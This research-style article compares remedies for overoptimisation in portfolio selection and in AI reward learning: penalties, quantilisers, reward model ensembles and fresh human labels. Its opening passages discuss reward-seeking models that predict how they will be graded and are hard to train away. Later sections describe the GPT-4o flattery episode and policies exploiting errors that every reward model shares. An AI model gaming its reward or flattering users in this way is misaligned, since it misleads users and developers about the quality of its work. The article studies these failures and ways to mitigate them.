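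Doing the task as intended also works in every environment, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over honest work. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. Elsewhere, the two strategies earn the same reward, and how common each was at the start of training matters more. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally that the result of training depends on how common a way of thinking was likely to be at the outset as well as on how much reward it earns.

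Højmark and colleagues argue that reward-seeking is hard to train away because a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts how it will be graded will score as well as an honest one in every environment the developer adds. More varied training could remove narrow tricks, such as a lookup table, but leave reward-seeking unchanged or strengthen it.

### What developers publish

Outsiders learn about most of these incidents only if the developer describes them. In a May 2025 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison recalls criticising OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o episode as "relatively thin" and welcomes the second as much more detailed. Only the second mentions the A/B test and the expert testers' doubts, and without it nobody outside the company would have known that the warning signs conflicted.

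Published incidents also don't show how often such failures happen. OpenAI's two accounts explain what went wrong with one of the five major updates it had made to GPT-4o since launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024. Users can easily notice flattery, but a model that gave slightly worse medical advice in a more reassuring tone might get just as many thumbs-up and never prompt an investigation. Investors eventually learn what a financial strategy earned, even if the bank then withdraws it, whereas nobody ever checks the answers to much of what people ask an AI system.

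## Tests of remedies in portfolio choice and reward learning

Investors and AI developers use similar remedies for overoptimisation. Some limit how far the optimiser can move from a safe starting point, and others mark down the least certain estimates. Both leave the errors in the proxy unchanged. Collecting new evidence reduces those errors, but it is expensive, and investors often can't do it.

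### Limits on portfolio weights

The simplest limit is a ban on short selling. Ravi Jagannathan and Tongshu Ma showed in 2003 that in a minimum-variance portfolio, this ban has the same effect as changing the covariance matrix. Noguer i Alonso (2026) calls this "constraint-induced shrinkage" in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*.

Suppose an investor estimates that two assets have volatilities of 10% and 20% and a correlation of 0.8, and wants the mix with the lowest variance. If short selling is allowed, the investor puts 133% in the first asset and −33% in the second, because shorting the second hedges the first. With short selling banned, the investor puts everything in the first. Without the ban, the investor would choose that same portfolio after lowering the estimate of the second asset's volatility to 16.7% and the estimate of the correlation to 0.6.

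The general argument is short. At the constrained optimum, the weights satisfy $\Sigma w=\lambda\mathbf 1+\delta$, where $\delta_i$ measures how strongly the ban holds back asset $i$ and is zero for every asset in the portfolio. Now define

$$\tilde\Sigma=\Sigma-\delta\mathbf 1^{\top}-\mathbf 1\delta^{\top}$$

The weights sum to one and $\delta^{\top}w=0$, so $\tilde\Sigma w=\lambda\mathbf 1$, which is the condition for a minimum without any ban.

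The adjustment lowers the covariances of the assets that the optimiser would have sold short. Those assets have high estimated covariances with the rest, and unusually high estimates are more likely to be too high. The ban partly corrects the correlation of 0.8 if it was due to sampling error, but raises the portfolio's volatility from 8.9% to 10% if it was accurate.

In DeMiguel and colleagues' 2006 comparison, minimum variance with a ban on short selling performed best among the optimising models, though not significantly better than equal weighting. The ban does not correct overestimated returns on assets the investor may buy. For example, Broadie's simulated investor, who could not sell short, still put everything in one security whose estimated return was too high by chance.

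### KL and chi-squared penalties

Designers usually limit an AI policy with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It is also not guaranteed to work when errors are heavy-tailed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation with a single reward model, and a penalty that strong noticeably reduced the final gold score. Early stopping lowers the score less, but the designer has to know when to stop.

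*Correlated Proxies* proposes replacing KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb E_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\right]$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes each output, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. An output that has become a million times as likely counts as about 14 in the KL average and as a million in the chi-squared average. Kwa and colleagues' construction for heavy-tailed scores depends on this difference. In the earlier example, their policy gained more than 3,600 points of proxy score with a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, but its chi-squared divergence would be about 13 million.

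The chi-squared penalty comes with a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure both in standard deviations. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy at divergence $\chi^2$ can shift the average of that error by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so

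$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 4, a proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the proxy gain is below 1.2, the true objective is not guaranteed to improve.

The guarantee requires both rewards to have finite variance under the reference policy, so it does not hold if either has sufficiently heavy tails. The right penalty strength also depends on $r$, which a designer can estimate only by measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

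When an agent takes many steps, the designer's choice of which distributions to compare also matters. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin at each step looks close to the reference policy action by action, but the patient's glucose can drift far out of the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* therefore penalises changes in how often the agent reaches each combination of state and action. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, this is the same as comparing the distributions of its answers.

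The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
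| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Optimisation without a penalty did worse than the reference policy on every task. Most of the improvement in insulin dosing came from comparing states as well as actions, since a KL penalty on the same quantities reached −48.9. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states did best, at −10.24. For the language model, the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between training runs. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a developer usually can't do, but they found that chi-squared penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

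### Quantilisers and best-of-n

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser* in 2016. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of the reference policy's outputs, instead of choosing the single best one. No output can be more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. So if the reference policy does serious harm once in 100,000 outputs, a quantiliser with $q=1\%$ does so at most once in 1,000, however wrong the scores are.

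In exchange for this guarantee, the designer gives up the benefit of a wider search. In the earlier example, where true values and errors are normally distributed with equal variance, this quantiliser gets an average true value of 1.88, while the best-scoring of a thousand options averages 2.29. The guarantee also offers little protection if the reference policy often does harm. *Correlated Proxies* lists quantilisers as an alternative but does not include them in its experiments.

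Best-of-n has a similar property, since it can make an output at most $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this to bound the damage from reward model errors. If the reward model's squared error averages $\varepsilon^2$ on the reference policy's outputs, it averages at most $n\varepsilon^2$ on the chosen ones, so the typical error is at most $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. With an error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.16 for ten samples and 0.5 for a hundred. More samples also make it more likely that a good answer is among them, so the guarantee is best at some intermediate $n$. Huang and colleagues prove that the damage does grow at this rate for some problems.

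In best-of-n, the number of sampled answers, n, sets both the amount of computing and the optimisation pressure. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method based on the chi-squared penalty. It draws a batch of answers and uses them to calculate a cutoff score. It then draws new answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff.

Suppose 90% of answers score 0.5, 9% score 0.8 and 1% score 1.0, and the penalty coefficient is 0.1. The cutoff is then 0.43, and the method returns a top-scoring answer about 6% of the time. A KL penalty with the same coefficient would return one 35% of the time, and best-of-1,000 sampling would almost always return one. The method loses little by choosing these answers so rarely if their scores are mostly errors, but it misses most of the benefit if the scores are accurate.

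On school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-$n$ rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while accuracy under the new method levelled off. The designer still has to choose the coefficient, and its ideal value depends on the reward model's error and on how often the reference policy already gives good answers. The theorem guarantees only a minimum level of performance, so accuracy can still fall with more samples if it starts above that level.

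### Shrinkage and robust portfolios

Instead of limiting positions, an investor can change the estimates before optimising. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf's widely used method replaces the sample covariance matrix $S$ with a weighted average

$$\hat\Sigma=(1-a)\,S+a\,F$$

where $F$ is a simple target, such as a matrix in which all assets are uncorrelated. The method estimates the weight $a$ from the data, choosing more shrinkage when the sample is noisier.

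A small amount of shrinkage can greatly change a portfolio. In DeMiguel and colleagues' example of two nearly identical assets, a one-percentage-point error in one expected return led to holdings of 635% and −535%. Moving the covariance matrix 10% of the way towards uncorrelated assets lowers the correlation from 0.99 to 0.89 and changes the holdings to 101% and −1%. The original correlation was correct, so shrinkage makes the covariance matrix less accurate, but it also makes the optimiser much less sensitive to the error in returns.

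Shrinkage also reduces the damage from fitting noise. With 100 uncorrelated assets and 200 periods of data, the minimum-variance portfolio in the earlier table had a true volatility of 2.8%, against 2.0% for equal weights. Shrinking the covariance estimate halfway to the target lowers the portfolio's volatility to about 2.1%. This is a favourable case because the target is correct. If the assets share a strong common influence, a target without correlations makes the investor underestimate risk. Covariance shrinkage also doesn't correct overestimated returns. In DeMiguel and colleagues' tests, models that corrected for estimation error had no consistent advantage over equal weighting.

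*Robust optimisation* deals with expected returns directly. The investor defines a set of plausible values around the estimates and picks the portfolio with the best result in the worst case. If the set is an ellipsoid, this means maximising

$$\hat\mu^{\top}x-\kappa\sqrt{x^{\top}\Xi\,x}$$

where $x$ lists the holdings, $\Xi$ describes the uncertainty in the estimated returns and $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose two assets have estimated returns of 9% and 8%, with independent standard errors of 4 points and 1 point. With $\kappa=1$, the investor puts about 12% in the first asset, even though its estimate is higher.

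Cornuéjols, Elçi and Patil, in *Addressing Estimation Errors on Expected Asset Returns through Robust Portfolio Optimization*, tested robust optimisation on simulated returns modelled on US stocks. With the best settings, the robust portfolio closed an average of 6.1% of the gap in expected return between the ordinary optimised portfolio and the best possible one, and 8% when expected returns drifted over time. In one monthly test, the average return rose only from 1.030% to 1.035%, but its standard deviation across simulations fell from 0.039 to 0.030 percentage points, so the main benefit was more consistent results.

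In the monthly tests, choosing $\Xi$ to penalise volatile assets less closed more of the gap than penalising them more, even though average returns are harder to estimate for those assets. Penalising them less closed between 3.5% and 5.2% of the gap, while penalising them more closed only 0.5% at low risk and widened it by 7.1% at the highest risk level. The better penalty probably worked by favouring volatile assets, which may have had higher returns in the data behind the simulations. It can't have worked by discounting the least certain estimates, because it penalised those least. Penalising volatile assets more gave better Sharpe ratios, but a simple minimum-variance portfolio beat every robust one in the monthly tests, with a ratio of 0.174 against at most 0.155.

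Cornuéjols and colleagues also prove that, however bad the estimates are, some choice of $\Xi$ gives a portfolio almost as good as the best one. But constructing that $\Xi$ requires already knowing the best portfolio.

### Ensembles of reward models

AI developers can gauge uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing their scores. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained five models on the same data with different random seeds, and mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. They combined the scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

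In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's lowest score, or its average minus the variance, prevented any decline in the gold score, but the plain average still overoptimised with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed. The developer has to train five reward models and run all five on every output.

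These five models were copies of one pretrained language model, and the labels came from a gold model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human labels and also pretrained five language models from scratch, which takes far more compute. For the Reddit summarisation task, they used a larger reward model to measure how often the best-of-n summaries beat ordinary ones. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

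The ensembles did not stop the policies from exploiting errors shared by all members. Eisenstein and colleagues documented five such exploits. After training against an ensemble, a chat assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors.

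Disagreement among the members of a reward model ensemble is useful for answers similar to their training data. On answers far from that data, the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and optimisation pushes the policy towards such answers.

### Errors that every member shares

The limit on what an ensemble can do follows from a formula that also applies to an equally weighted portfolio. Suppose $J$ reward models each have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two is $\rho$. As Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out, the average score has error variance

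$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 60% of its original value, and no number of models can reduce it below 50%. Likewise, an investor can't diversify away a risk that affects every share. Afrin and Shihab bound how much best-of-n overstates the winner's quality. In this example, with 1,000 samples, their bound falls by 23% with five models and by 29% with infinitely many.

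Disagreement among an ensemble's members doesn't reveal the error they share. Suppose every reward model adds two points for a confident tone. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were two points better, so no calculation from the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concludes that, for large ensembles, the optimised policy converges to the best policy for the gold reward if the members are unbiased, and to the best policy for the biased average if they share a bias.

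Methods that discount uncertain rewards generally need an assumption to exclude this case. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in simple simulated environments, and explicitly assumes that the size of the reward's error is limited by the measured uncertainty. An error shared by all the models and annotators violates that assumption.

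### Pessimistic rewards and mean-variance utility

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the rules for combining scores from one principle. Instead of a single score, each response has a probability distribution $p$ of possible rewards. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence between them. The worst the adversary can do is

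$$\tilde r=\min_Q\left\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\}=-\beta\ln\mathbb E_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this becomes

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, a response with mean 5 and variance 4 scores 3, and one with mean 4 and variance 0.5 scores 3.75, so the second ranks higher. The rule approaches the plain average as $\beta$ grows, and its exact version approaches the lowest score in the ensemble as $\beta$ shrinks to zero.

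The formula for normally distributed rewards has the same form as a mean-variance investor's utility, with the risk aversion $\gamma$ equal to $1/\beta$. Hahami and colleagues identify the exact expression as the entropic risk measure, a quantity from mathematical finance, but they do not compare their work with portfolio choice in the main text.

An investor's variance measures risk in the payoff, which remains even if the investor knows every probability exactly, whereas the variance of a reward measures uncertainty about the estimate, which would disappear if the designer knew the true reward. Investors subtract variance because they dislike risk, but a designer who wants the highest average quality has no such reason. If the means were accurate posterior averages, Smith and Winkler's analyst would choose the response with mean 5. The penalty makes sense if the designer especially wants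 to avoid bad outcomes, or if the means are too high where the variance is large, as tends to happen under optimisation.

The caution also depends on assuming an adversary, which gives the variance term its minus sign. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation in which the sign is plus, so the two responses score 7 and 4.25. They use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, which they say is only for simplicity.

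The formula's accuracy depends on the variance estimate, which has a typical error of about 71% with five ensemble members, even if the rewards are normal. The formula, which assumes normal rewards, can also be too pessimistic. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 5 points and two give it 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the formula gives −0.44, which is lower than any model's score, while the exact expression gives 0.80. If the reward distribution has a heavy lower tail, the exact expression can be minus infinity. For such cases, Hahami and colleagues suggest measures based on the worst few per cent of outcomes, like the expected shortfall in bank regulation.

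### Policy updates and the Markowitz formula

A second result resembles the optimal portfolio itself. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, ask which small change to a policy is least likely to make it worse than the reference policy. They assume that the estimated rewards $R$ equal the true ones plus normal errors with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best change in the probabilities of the responses to a prompt is then

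$$\pi-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\;\propto\;\Sigma^{-1}(R-c\mathbf 1)$$

where the constant $c$ makes the changes add up to zero. As in the Markowitz portfolio, $\frac1\gamma\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, the inverse covariance matrix multiplies a list of estimated advantages.

For example, three responses might have estimated rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and independent errors with variances of 4, 1 and 1. The constant is then 1.67, and the probabilities of the responses change in the proportions 0.33, 0.33 and −0.67. The first response has the highest estimate but gains no more probability than the second. If all three variances were equal, the proportions would be 1, 0 and −1.

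The probability of ending up worse also has a counterpart in finance, the chance of earning less than the risk-free rate. For a normally distributed return, this chance depends only on the Sharpe ratio. Noguer i Alonso writes a portfolio's Sharpe ratio as the highest possible Sharpe ratio multiplied by the cosine of an angle. Banerjee and colleagues do not mention portfolios in their main text, but they obtain the same cosine in their formula for the policy's risk. The safest policy change therefore corresponds to the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio.

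Here too, $\Sigma$ describes risk in the payoff for Markowitz and uncertainty in the estimate for the policy. The two are closely related when an investor estimates expected returns by averaging $T$ independent periods, because the covariance matrix of the estimation errors is then $\Sigma/T$. The plug-in portfolio therefore already discounts uncertain returns in the right proportions, provided the investor knows $\Sigma$, but it can still be harmful because its positions are too large. The theorem on policies also leaves the size of the change open, since it gives only the best direction for a small step.

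Banerjee and colleagues designed an example to show the benefit of accounting for uncertainty, with three options, the worst of which has the highest and least certain estimate. Across 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, a policy that ignored the uncertainty did worse than choosing at random in 39% of cases, compared with 0.15% for a policy that used it. In broader simulations with 50 to 1,000 options, accounting for uncertainty reduced the risk from 16–19% to 5–7%.

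In those simulations, subtracting a small variance penalty from the score left the risk about the same, and subtracting a larger one substantially increased it in most cases. The uncertain options were not systematically overestimated, so the penalty moved probability away from good options as well as bad ones.

They then trained language models using 20 reward models and judged the results with a separate reward model. The table gives the probability that the trained policy was worse than the reference policy, at the smallest and largest distances it could move.

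| Policy | Training method | Smallest distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Ordinary | 16% | 38% |
| | Variance subtracted | 16% | 37% |
| | Weighted by inverse variance | 15% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Ordinary | 28% | 64% |
| | Variance subtracted | 27% | 62% |
| | Weighted by inverse variance | 7% | 5% |

The improvement for the larger model is striking, but the measure counts only how often a policy gets worse, not how much it improves. A very cautious method could do well on it while improving the policy little. The method that subtracted variance used a weight of 0.1, which Banerjee and colleagues describe as the best setting in the earlier ensemble work. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in their best runs with that method. At that coefficient, the formula of Hahami and colleagues would set the weight at 50. The test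 therefore provides little evidence about the formula's recommended setting.

Unlike the theory, the practical method ignores correlations between the errors of different responses. It also keeps the usual KL penalty, because the ideal constraint is impractical for long texts. The theorem covers only steps too small to reduce any response's probability to zero. In simulations with much larger steps, the measured risk was 2.8%, compared with the formula's prediction of 0.8%, and in one of 20 cases the supposedly safest method was riskier than the ordinary one.

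Measuring the uncertainty is itself difficult. When Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models identically, the models' scores for the preferred answers to reasoning questions had an average variance of 4.71, but the gap between the preferred and rejected answers had a variance of only 0.09. The models mostly ranked the answers the same way and by similar margins, but their scores had different zero points. A penalty on the variance of the raw scores would treat that harmless difference as uncertainty about quality.

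### Fresh human labels

New human judgements of the current policy's answers can reduce the reward model's error. Huang and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no method of choosing among a policy's answers, however much computing it uses, can reduce the loss below a floor proportional to the reward model's typical error. Reducing the error therefore lowers the floor, while penalties and discounts can only bring the loss closer to it.

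New labels can also reveal a bias that every model in an ensemble shares. Suppose people prefer the reference policy's answers to the new policy's 60% of the time, while every reward model scores the new policy higher. With about 100 comparisons, a split that uneven is unlikely to be chance. Correcting the reward model takes many more comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues' law implies that the gain from adding them grows very slowly. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, retraining on new labels reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, and those labels came from a gold model, not from people.

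Developers who can afford to label only some answers may gain nothing by picking those on which the reward models disagree. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which this did no better than choosing answers at random. Labellers can't use disagreement to find errors that all the models make, such as rewarding the assistant's excessive use of lists.

Random errors in human labels can look like a bias that all the reward models share. If one person rates an answer too low by accident, every model appears to have overrated it. Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this effect with two independent ratings of each answer. The developer measures the models' errors against each rating separately and calculates the covariance between the two sets of errors, in which the raters' noise cancels out on average. This works only if the raters' mistakes are unrelated, so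 it does not remove a bias that both raters share, such as a liking for flattery.

Investors can't order new evidence in this way. They can wait for more returns or use a longer history, but old returns may no longer be relevant. When Cornuéjols and colleagues simulated 11 US industry sectors whose expected returns drifted as they had in the past, portfolios based on the latest two years of monthly data did better than those based on the latest five.
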